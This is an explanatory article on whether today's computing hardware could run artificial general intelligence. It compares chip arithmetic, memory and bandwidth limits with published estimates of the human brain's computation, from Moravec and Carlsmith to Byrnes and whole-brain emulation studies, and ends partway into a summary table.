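# Is today's computing hardware enough to run artificial general intelligence?

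## What it means for hardware to be enough

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do nearly all the intellectual work a capable human can do, including learning new kinds of work. There is no general agreement that any existing program qualifies. The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing, who asked in a 1950 paper whether a machine could pass for a human in typed conversation. People have argued ever since about how powerful a computer such a program would need. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people meaning different things by "AGI" and "enough".

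### How high the bar is

Today's hardware is already enough if the standard for AGI is low. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current large language models (programs that read and write text, such as those behind chatbots) are AGI by any reasonable standard. Erika Johnson's summary of the essay for UC San Diego lists three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues credit current models with the first two and point out that few humans reach the third. If they are right, the machines that already run these models are enough, and the only remaining question is their price.

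The question is open again under a stricter definition. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split human cognition into ten equally weighted areas and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, which covers the ability to keep learning new things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of definitions and finds that the same models pass one standard and fail another. The definition used here includes learning new kinds of work, so the zeros for memory storage matter, and the question becomes whether today's hardware could run software that may not exist yet.

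An even higher standard would be a system with the peak skill of every human expert at once. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a lower standard, a machine big enough to do any given task that a human brain can do. The higher standard can't require less hardware, since a machine that meets it also meets the lower one, but how much more it requires is unknown.

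### Arithmetic, precision and memory

Computing work is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. 1e15 is shorthand for a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

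A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. Numbers with fewer bits take less circuitry to multiply and less room to store. The figures below are for the H100, a widely used AI chip, and come from NVIDIA's datasheet. The 16-bit and 8-bit speeds are half of those in the datasheet, which assume that half the numbers in the calculation are zeros the chip can skip.

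| Precision | Bytes per number | Peak FLOP/s | Numbers that fit in 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 8 | 6.7e13 | 10 billion |
| 16-bit | 2 | 9.9e14 | 40 billion |
| 8-bit | 1 | 2.0e15 | 80 billion |

So the same chip is about thirty times faster at 8 bits than at 64. Advertised speeds are usually 64-bit for scientific supercomputers and 16-bit or lower for AI chips, so a comparison that ignores the difference in precision can be off by more than a factor of ten.

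The last column of the table depends on memory capacity, the number of bytes a machine can hold ready for use. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the processor can fetch from that memory, is a separate limit. For the H100, it is 3.35e12. No real program reaches the processor's peak arithmetic speed, and the share it does reach is called its utilisation. According to *All About Rooflines* in *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook that Google DeepMind engineers published in 2025, H100s usually reach around 80 to 85% of the claimed peak when data arrives on time, and less when the arithmetic units have to wait for it.

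Carlsmith's report is about FLOP/s, and it assumes as much memory and bandwidth as the arithmetic needs. He says explicitly that his numbers don't show which actual computers would be enough. One of his examples is a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which needed 10,000 terabytes to store its connection strengths. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Replacing storage with extra computation in this way is often possible but usually slow.

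### A test for one copy

These quantities combine into a test with two conditions. The working data must fit in memory. And each step of the program takes at least

> the larger of: FLOP needed ÷ (utilisation × peak FLOP/s), and bytes moved ÷ bandwidth.

The larger of the two applies because a chip can usually fetch data and calculate at the same time, so the slower activity sets the pace. If the two don't overlap at all, the step takes their sum, which is at most twice as long. The bound is therefore a tight one by the standards of this subject, where people argue over factors of a thousand. (Utilisation here means the share of peak speed that the chip reaches when data is on hand. Otherwise the formula would count the waiting twice.)

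Take a language model with 10 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine what it does. It produces text one token at a time, a token being about three quarters of an English word. For each token it uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs 2e10 FLOP. At 16-bit precision the parameters fill 20 GB, and the chip has to fetch all of them for each token. Now run it on an H100, rounded to 1e15 FLOP/s, with 80% utilisation:

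- Fit: 20 GB goes into 80 GB easily.
- Arithmetic: 2e10 ÷ (0.8 × 1e15) is 25 millionths of a second.
- Data movement: 2e10 bytes ÷ 3.35e12 bytes per second is about 6 thousandths of a second.

Fetching data from memory takes about 240 times as long as calculating, so a chip with ten times the arithmetic speed would not make the model any faster. The model generates at most about 170 tokens a second. A person talking at 150 words a minute produces about 3 tokens a second, so the model exceeds the speed of speech by a wide margin. Writing out long reasoning before each answer would use up much of it.

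A model ten times bigger, with 100 billion parameters, fills 200 GB and fails the first condition on a single chip, even though its arithmetic would take only 0.25 milliseconds per token. It needs at least three chips, and data then has to travel between them. The textbook's example of two linked chips assumes 4.5e10 bytes per second in each direction, while a comparable chip's memory supplies 8.2e11, so the links can become the bottleneck.

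Some models use only a fraction of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token. A model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, needs the memory of a 100-billion-parameter model but roughly the arithmetic and data movement of a 10-billion-parameter one.

### Four questions under one name

The test determines whether one copy can run at human speed. Speed matters because most work has deadlines. For example, one of Carlsmith's sample tasks is to review a scientific paper within a week, as well as an average reviewer would. A machine a hundred times too slow would take about two years.

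Hardware that can run a copy may not run it at an affordable price. Carlsmith's two reference machines in 2020 were a chip that ran about 1e14 FLOP/s and cost roughly $10,000, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which ran about 4e17 FLOP/s and cost roughly $1 billion. Software that needed all of Fugaku to do one person's job would show that the hardware was sufficient, but it would be too expensive to use for that job. An expensive machine could still be worth its price if it performed well enough. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* considers a machine that costs a thousand times as much as a human worker and performs a thousand times as well. It would be worth buying even if no machine at the price of a human worker could yet match one. This depends on how performance grows with added hardware, which AI Impacts says it does not know.

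Whether hardware is enough also depends on how many copies it can run, since a single copy would be a curiosity but millions would change the labour market. The natural unit for counting the supply is the H100-equivalent, roughly 1e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, but the number of copies can't be found by simply dividing up that total. In the worked example, the chip spends nearly all its time fetching parameters, which it can then use for many conversations in the same pass. According to the textbook, arithmetic on an H100 takes as long as fetching the parameters at about 300 tokens per pass. Each conversation also needs some memory of its own, so the true number may be smaller, but a chip that can run one copy can often run many. A hardware overhang occurs when the hardware for a great many powerful systems exists before the software does.

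All of this concerns running the software, which engineers call inference. Training, the computation that produces the software's parameters, takes vastly more computation than a single use. ResNet-152, an image classifier that Carlsmith cites, took about a billion times as much arithmetic to train as it takes to classify one picture. Discovering what to train takes still more computation, because it involves failed experiments. The world could easily have machines powerful enough to run AGI but none powerful enough to develop it.

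### Why the answer depends on the algorithm

The test takes as inputs the FLOP and bytes that a program needs, and two programs with the same abilities can differ in those needs by an arbitrarily large factor. The clearest demonstration is AIXItl, a fully specified general agent. Marcus Hutter first described it in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and gave a longer account in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003).

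AIXItl is a cut-down version of AIXI, an idealised agent that acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. AIXI chooses its actions by averaging over every computable environment that fits its experience so far, with simpler environments counting for more. Hutter gives arguments that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. No computer can run it either, because the average is uncomputable. AIXItl gets round this by considering only programs of at most l bits that take at most t time steps per cycle:

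1. It writes out every possible string of some chosen length and keeps those that are valid proofs that a particular program never overstates the reward it can expect.
2. It discards any of the proven programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle it runs all the survivors on the history so far and cuts off any that exceed t steps.
4. It takes the action proposed by whichever program claims the highest expected reward, receives the next observation, and goes back to the previous step.

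Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, measured by those claimed rewards, as any program within the limits for which a short enough proof exists. So if a human-level program of that kind exists, AIXItl will find it without a person having to.

But AIXItl's time per cycle grows as t·2^l. Even if every candidate program finished in a single operation, a chip doing 1e15 operations a second would need about one second per cycle at l = 50 bits, and each further bit would double that. At l = 1,000 bits, a cycle would take about 1e301 operations. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculates from the universe's energy and age that all the matter in it can have performed no more than 1e120 operations since the Big Bang, a figure AIXItl passes at l = 400.

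A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, about one sentence of text, whereas the small language model in the worked example takes up 160 billion bits. The preparatory search through proofs needs even more computation, because Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs they are about. He says that a direct implementation is possible at best for toy environments, and that removing the factor 2^l without giving up generality will almost certainly be very hard.

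Hutter's theory separates efficiency in learning from experience from efficiency in computing time. AIXI learns from experience extremely efficiently, but its design does not take computing time into account. Breaking a standard public-key cipher counts as easy for AIXI because the rule it has to learn is short, even though applying the rule means finding the prime factors of an enormous number. Any practical program has to use both experience and computing time efficiently.

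Hardware requirements therefore belong to particular programs, not to AGI as such. It is sensible to call today's hardware enough if some program, known or unknown, does the work and passes the test on today's machines.

### Enough is easier to show than necessary

On that reading, a single example of a general intelligence running on a given amount of computing power would show that the amount is enough. Showing that it is the minimum is harder, because someone would have to rule out every program that needs less computing power, including those nobody has thought of.

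Carlsmith explains this with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a bridge out of bricks, and the only bridge you know of contains 100,000. You can conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you have learned very little about whether a better design would need only 20,000. Similarly, the human brain is the one known example of general intelligence, and a brain estimate is an estimate of the FLOP/s that would be enough to match its performance, given the right software. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, but he doesn't claim that this is the minimum.

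The brain may be better evidence about the minimum than this suggests. Paul Christiano, a technical advisor on the report, told Carlsmith that he expected at least some tasks for which the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and also use most of its resources. For those tasks, the amount of computation known to be enough would be close to the minimum needed. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, and it would be hard to test while neuroscientists still don't know what most of the brain's circuits compute. A minimum number of FLOP/s is also meaningful only with a limit on memory, since a program with enormous storage could look up its answers and calculate almost nothing.

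The "given the right software" clause also matters, because a program that fits on a given machine may exist mathematically even if no engineer or training process would ever find it. Carlsmith treats the FLOP/s needed by *findable* software as a separate quantity, which may well be larger than the minimum needed by any possible program.

If a computer exceeds a sound estimate of the brain's computation and has the memory and bandwidth to match, the hardware is enough, but the software is still missing. If the computer falls short by a factor of a thousand, the question stays open, because someone may yet design a general intelligence that needs less computation than the brain.

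## How much arithmetic the human brain's work might require

Published estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain range from about 1e12 to more than 1e21 operations a second, and estimates for simulating a brain molecule by molecule are higher still. Most of the people who made these estimates start from similar counts of the brain's cells. They disagree mainly about how much of the activity in and between those cells a computer would have to reproduce.

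### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, takes each fibre to report edges and movements in one small patch of the image. His calculation has four steps:

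1. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
2. A million detections, one per fibre, need 1e8 instructions.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes 1e9 instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 1e14.

An instruction is not quite the same thing as a FLOP, but the difference is small next to the other uncertainties.

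*Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how Moravec got to this number. In the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and arrived at 1e12 operations a second. His colleagues thought that horribly pessimistic, because their computers did only 1e6 and his adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing machines were already enough. In the mid-1980s Moravec worked out a figure of 1e9 for the retina, scaled it up by the number of neurons (nerve cells), and got 1e13. In the 1990s he scaled it by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 1e14.

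The last tenfold rise came entirely from the choice of measure used to scale from retina to brain, and other measures change the result further. Scaling by the neuron counts in the 1998 chapter, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, gives only 1e12. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, the short version of his study, Carlsmith (2020) also considers scaling by mass, synapses and energy use. The resulting factors lie between 1e3 and 1e6, so scaling up Moravec's retina figure could give anything from 1e12 to 1e15.

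Moravec's figure for the retina may be much too low. Carlsmith points out that, besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected stimulus is missing, and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately would need something like 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up in the same way gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers and gives them little weight. Nobody has shown that the networks need to be as large as they are, and the retina is more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience.

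Moravec's one cross-check on his brain estimate came from chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using special-purpose chips. *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998) rates the machine at 3e12 instructions a second, about a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and concludes that the result supports the estimate. But the match is weak evidence either way, because nobody has measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov used, and a better chess program would have won with less hardware.

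Moravec's figure of 1e14 instructions a second comes to 1,000 a second for each of 100 billion neurons. He concedes that this is probably not enough to simulate a neuron. He had in mind very efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons without modelling individual neurons.

### Counting signals between neurons

Most other estimates start from individual neurons. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre called the axon. The axon's branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. A spike arriving at a synapse makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire its own spike, by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. So one can multiply the number of synapses by the number of spikes that reach each one per second and the number of operations each arrival counts as.

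The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a calculation of this kind in 2005, which Carlsmith reports in his survey of earlier estimates. Kurzweil assumed 1e11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 1e14 connections in total. A connection can reset in 5 milliseconds, so he assumed that each one passes 200 signals a second, which gives about 1e16 signals a second across the brain. For a simulation detailed enough to capture a personality, he gave an upper bound of 1e19 calculations a second. This allows 1,000 calculations per signal to cover interactions in the dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs).

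Carlsmith thinks that average rates of 100 spikes a second or more, which many of these estimates assume, are far too high. Neurons can fire that fast briefly, but each spike uses energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 would use more than the whole body. He estimated that the average in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was 0.16. If the average is between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, Kurzweil's method gives 1e13 to 1e14 instead of 1e16, and 1e16 to 1e17 instead of 1e19.

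### Carlsmith's main calculation

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. He gives the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells well enough to do the brain's work. (Moravec's retina calculation belongs to the functional method, in which one finds a piece of the brain that software can imitate and scales up. The limit and communication methods come below.)

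The mechanistic method depends on an argument about what can be left out. A neuron is full of complicated chemistry, but whatever happens inside it can affect the brain's work only by changing the signals it sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right for every cell can therefore ignore or summarise the rest. For the signals that arrive at synapses, the calculation is:

> 1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

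The synapse count comes from estimates of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, and the firing rate mostly from energy budgets like Lennie's.

The low figure of one FLOP comes from treating a spike's arrival as a single addition, in which the computer adds the strength of the synapse to a running total for the receiving neuron. No multiplication is needed, because a spike either happens or doesn't. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, since estimates of how much information a synapse's strength holds range from a fraction of a bit to about five bits. The high figure of 100 FLOP allows for complications. The largest one he quantifies is the way a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated at 40 FLOP.

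The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more, whether or not a spike has arrived. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. A simple model that adds up inputs and fires at a threshold takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. The top of the range covers the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the electrical currents through the cell's membrane. For 1e11 neurons, the range is again 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, so including it hardly changes the total at this level of precision.

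The arithmetic needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows exactly how the brain learns. Various models of learning would fit in the same range, and many of the processes are slow, so a computer might not need to update them often. Carlsmith still counts learning as a significant source of uncertainty.

Carlsmith then considers other ways brain cells influence each other, and doubts that any of them adds much to the computation required. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy. If modelling a glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, the total would at most roughly double. Some neurons also pass signals continuously through direct electrical connections. A model might have to update these a thousand times a second, compared with about once for an ordinary synapse, so they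 would have to be a thousand times rarer to be negligible. Carlsmith's guess that these connections don't matter much rests mainly on his impression that neuroscientists treat them as minor.

The assumption that could change the result most is that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. At 1,000 updates per synapse per second, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses need 1e17 to 1e18 updates a second, which must then be multiplied by the FLOP per update. Carlsmith regards the wasteful updates to idle synapses as an engineering problem, not a feature of the brain's work. That seems right in principle, since an idle synapse contributes nothing to the calculation, but today's AI chips are much better at regular arithmetic than at skipping unnecessary operations.

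### What his other methods add

Image recognition gives a second example of the functional method. The neural network EfficientNet-B2 takes about 1e9 FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 1e10 FLOP/s to keep up. The visual cortex, which processes what we see, holds roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. Simple scaling by that share gives 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

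The 1e12 FLOP/s figure is too low to take at face value, because the visual cortex is also involved in movement, prediction and learning, and image classifiers make mistakes on pictures that people find easy. But Carlsmith's range is far enough above 1e12 to allow for a lot of extra work, and he treats the comparison as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low. Eric Drexler made a similar comparison in 2019 with networks for image recognition, speech recognition and translation, and concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's capacity.

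The communication method starts from how fast information moves around the brain. AI Impacts estimated this rate and compared it with the same measure for a few computers whose FLOP/s were known. If the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as those computers, it does the equivalent of 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio, and Carlsmith did not check the estimate.

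Carlsmith weighs all four methods and judges that 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough, with a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 is required. He acknowledges that these are personal judgements and that he trained as a philosopher. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low figures than neuroscientists in general.

### A ceiling from physics

Carlsmith's limit method uses the brain's energy supply. When a computer erases one bit of information, it must give off at least a certain amount of heat. This is Landauer's principle, and the minimum is

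> k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Ordinary arithmetic erases information all the time. Someone who is told only that a sum came to 5 can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Engineers call such operations irreversible.

In 2016, Anders Sandberg applied Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, to the brain. He divided the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts by 1.3e-21 joules per bit and got a limit of 1.6e22 irreversible operations a second. At body temperature, Landauer's formula gives about 3e-21 joules per bit, which lowers the limit to 7e21. If a computer can reproduce each operation with one FLOP, about 1e22 FLOP/s is enough for anything the brain does.

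The true requirement could be above this limit, because Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for reversible operations, and a physical process that takes the brain very little energy might take a digital computer many FLOP to imitate. Carlsmith does not consider the argument for the limit conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed it.

The limit is often mistaken for an estimate. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, commenting on the forecasting site Metaculus, wrote that he would be surprised if evolution had not come within a couple of orders of magnitude of it, which would put the brain at around 1e20. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagrees in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He argues that a neuron uses energy on a spike in proportion to the length of the axon it travels along, but the spike only moves a bit from one place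 to another, which requires no irreversible computation. He also finds it very hard to believe that the brain does millions of FLOP of unavoidable work for every spike, as it would have to if it were near the limit.

Measurements support Byrnes here. In a 1998 study that Carlsmith cites, Simon Laughlin and colleagues found that neurons and synapses use 1e5 to 1e8 times as much energy as the thermodynamic minimum for the information they handle. If the same were true of the whole brain, a ceiling of 7e21 would become an estimate of 7e13 to 7e16, close to the range Carlsmith gets by counting spikes. The agreement could be a coincidence, but it is hard to explain if the brain runs close to the physical limit.

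### The case for 1e14 or less

Byrnes accepts the mechanistic method but thinks Carlsmith was too cautious with the inputs. He traces the figure of 1e15 synapses to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that rounds up several times and assumes every neuron has as many synapses as the large neurons in the cortex. He prefers 1e14. He also thinks the average firing rate, weighted by each neuron's number of synapses, is more likely to be 0.1 spikes a second than 1. These figures give 1e13 to 1e14 spikes arriving at synapses each second, and he is comfortable assuming one FLOP for each.

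Byrnes's more important argument is that simulating a device is different from doing what the device does. Suppose you want to multiply two numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly in a few steps. It could also simulate a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, and have the simulated calculator multiply them. That would mean tracking thousands of components as they change over time, and it would take orders of magnitude longer to produce the same answer. Byrnes thinks modelling neurons is like simulating the calculator, and that programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithms could write them directly for silicon chips.

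In 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to reproduce its behaviour perfectly at full speed on a PC with a 3-gigahertz processor, a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, though, people had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using imperfect emulators that needed patches for particular games. Simulating every transistor is harder still. In 2011 the fastest PC available could not run *Pong*, a game from 1972, that way in real time.

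Byrnes reduces the estimate by a factor of about 100 for this difference, and says he gives no justification for the number. He makes a further, smaller reduction for things like the sense of smell, which an AGI could do without. That is why he calls 1e14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. A high-end gaming graphics card can do about that much, though whether it would be enough also depends on memory.

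A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions, which Carlsmith mentions, works the way Byrnes describes. Complicated electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body appear to carry out a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication. A programmer who knew this could write the formula without simulating the biophysics. But for most of the brain, nobody knows the formula or whether a simple one exists.

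The factor of 100 is still doubtful. One FLOP per spike is already a drastic simplification, much closer to the imperfect emulator than to the transistor simulation, so Byrnes may be counting the same saving twice. His own example suggests this, since the imperfect emulators saved a factor of more than 100 compared with the perfect one but still needed a clock about eight times as fast as the console's. Leaving out the factor barely changes his conclusion, because the spike count alone gives 1e13 to 1e14.

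AGI could need fewer operations than the brain only if it used a better algorithm. Byrnes quotes Paul Christiano's remark that a program with the equivalent of a brain far smaller than an insect's can play chess much better than any human. Christiano thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but nobody knows how much better. Byrnes doesn't expect large gains from better algorithms, because he thinks that when people propose better designs for intelligence, the brain usually turns out to be using them already.

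He lists ways in which he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers miss an important principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and make up for it with brute force.

### The case for 1e20 and above

The strongest evidence for high estimates comes from studies of single neurons. A neuron's inputs arrive along branching dendrites, which can combine them in complicated ways and produce spikes of their own. Textbook models often leave this out and treat the neuron as a point that adds up its inputs. In one set of recordings from living rats, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell bodies did. Spikes use a lot of energy, so the dendritic ones probably do something useful.

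In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues tested how complicated a single neuron is. They took a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the cortex, fed it random inputs, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the thousandth of a second. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the model neuron, a single hidden layer was enough, so the difficulty seems to come from those receptors.

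Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network does about 10 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, per millisecond of simulated time. That is 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2e21 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons.

He gives several reasons not to take this as the brain's requirement. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound and expect a smaller one could do the job. They also demanded very precise predictions of both the spikes and the voltage, and the brain's work may not need such precision. The study was unpublished when he wrote, and he knew of no others like it. Finally, a system that takes a big computer to predict isn't necessarily as powerful as that computer. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do everything a supercomputer can.

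Earlier studies had approximated neurons with much simpler models. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to explain 94% of the variation in another detailed model neuron's output, and a one-layer network explained 82%. In 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted a model neuron's voltage with more than 90% accuracy by adding up its inputs and applying a single nonlinear function. The few per cent that these models missed may still be important.

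Dario Amodei, a technical advisor on Carlsmith's project, suggested a general reason why dendrites shouldn't add much computation. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and determining whether the neuron fires might take another 10. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, and each branch applies its own nonlinear function before passing on the result, the total rises from 1,010 FLOP to 1,120. A dendritic tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so even in the extreme case the total rises only about elevenfold.

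The argument works well if the computer processes every input at every time step, but poorly for Carlsmith's own estimate, which counts only inputs that receive a spike. With 1,000 inputs at one spike a second each, about one spike arrives per one-millisecond time step, and processing it takes one FLOP. If 100 or 1,000 branches also have to recalculate their functions at every step, the computation required could increase by a factor of 100 or 1,000. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and considers dendrites the largest uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine when neurons fire.

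Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, reached 1e21 in 2015 using a different method. He treated each neuron as a small convolutional network, the type of neural network then standard for recognising images, with the dendrites acting as its filters. Most of his total comes from the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and contains most of its neurons. He calls the figure a lower bound because it leaves out glia, protein signalling and changes in gene activity.

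Dettmers argues against expecting software to need less arithmetic than the brain, because natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to optimise an organ that uses so much of the body's energy. Byrnes answers that evolution was working with slow biological parts. In his view, the cerebellum is largely a workaround for slow signals between neurons, a problem that chips don't have. If he is right, an AGI wouldn't need most of the arithmetic in Dettmers's estimate. Neither can demonstrate his claim about the cerebellum, and the estimate of how much arithmetic an AGI needs changes by a factor of more than a thousand depending on who is right.

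In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) also give a high estimate of the brain's computation, 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. Ari Allyn-Feuer is a bioinformatician, and Ted Sanders is a semiconductor physicist who worked at OpenAI. They think an AGI could need much less computation than the brain, because software has fewer design constraints than biology, or much more, because early versions of anything tend to be inefficient. They give an 80% probability that the requirement is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, a range from 1e16 to 1e25 FLOP/s.

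They mainly ask whether an AGI will be able to do a human's work for less than $25 an hour by 2043, assuming that the software exists, and put the probability at 16%. They estimate that computers in 2023 were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains, and would improve by at most two in the following 15 years or so. That leaves a gap of three orders of magnitude, so an AGI would be cheap enough only if it needed about a thousandth of the computation they think the brain does.

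Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on the brain estimate. If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, which Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not, the requirement is five to six orders of magnitude below their figure for the brain. In that case, the whole cost gap had already closed when they wrote, so their pessimism about chips would hardly matter.

Forecasts on Metaculus fell in between. In January 2023, two months before the release of GPT-4, the median forecast of 108 people was that an AGI of human ability would need 3e17 FLOP/s five years after the first demonstration. Byrnes considers this at least 3,000 times too high. He suspects that some of the forecasters assumed algorithms would not improve much. He also notes that the Metaculus question sets a lower bar than his own, which is to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and that a huge, inefficient language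 model might meet the Metaculus standard. The forecast may therefore reflect the computing needs of the first systems to pass a test more than those of the brain.

### Copying the brain is a bigger job

The largest numbers come from research on whole brain emulation, which tries to build a working computer model of a particular brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as the brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. An AGI doesn't have to meet that standard, because it can do a person's work by any method its programmers devise or its training produces.

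The choice of level decides almost everything. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made rough estimates for different levels in 2008, and Carlsmith lists some of them:

- 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons
- 1e18 for a network of individual spiking neurons
- 1e25 for a model that includes the cells' metabolism
- 1e43 for the random behaviour of single molecules

Most participants at a workshop on the subject thought the necessary level of detail was between the spiking network and the metabolism, or 1e18 to 1e25. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated about 4e29 for a molecular simulation of the brain in real time. Excluding simulations of single molecules, the estimates range from 1e15 to nearly 1e30.

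Seventeen years after Sandberg and Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They report that, at simpler levels of detail, a single graphics processor can now simulate an insect-sized nervous system, and large clusters have run simplified simulations approaching the scale of a human brain. For mammal-sized brains, they write, the main hardware limits are now memory and the connections between chips, not processing speed. These simulations don't think, because nobody has the data to set their parameters correctly, but they do show that a shortage of FLOP/s no longer limits the work at the coarser levels of detail.

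### Where the burden of proof lies

Carlsmith noticed that the experts' answers depended heavily on their starting assumptions. Some start with a simple model that has worked in a few cases and ask for evidence that anything more complicated is necessary. Others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. Since there isn't much evidence of either kind, they tend to stay close to those assumptions.

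Simple models may have succeeded because the parts of the nervous system they describe happen to be simple, so their success doesn't settle how much arithmetic the rest of the brain needs. Carlsmith partly answers this objection by pointing out that researchers have done best with circuits near the senses and muscles, whose inputs and outputs are also the easiest to measure. The lack of success deeper in the brain could therefore be due to a lack of data rather than a need for bigger models.

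The worm *C. elegans* illustrates the difficulty. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the map can now reproduce some specific behaviours, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. A shortage of computing power can't be the main reason. At a million FLOP/s per neuron, the top of Carlsmith's range, the whole worm would need only 3e8 FLOP/s, far less than a phone can supply.

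More data may not be enough either. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor used in early home computers. Although they could observe and change every part of it, the methods did not reveal how it processes information.

High estimates of the arithmetic needed to do the brain's work would become irrelevant if a design that used less arithmetic could do the same work. A low estimate can also be wrong if it leaves out something the work depends on, but neuroscientists could in principle find that mistake.

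| Source | Estimate (operations per second) | Method | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | 1e12 | Switching operations in the brain and in circuits | The two kinds of switching are comparable |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 1e13 | Retina, scaled by neuron count | The retina only detects edges and motion |
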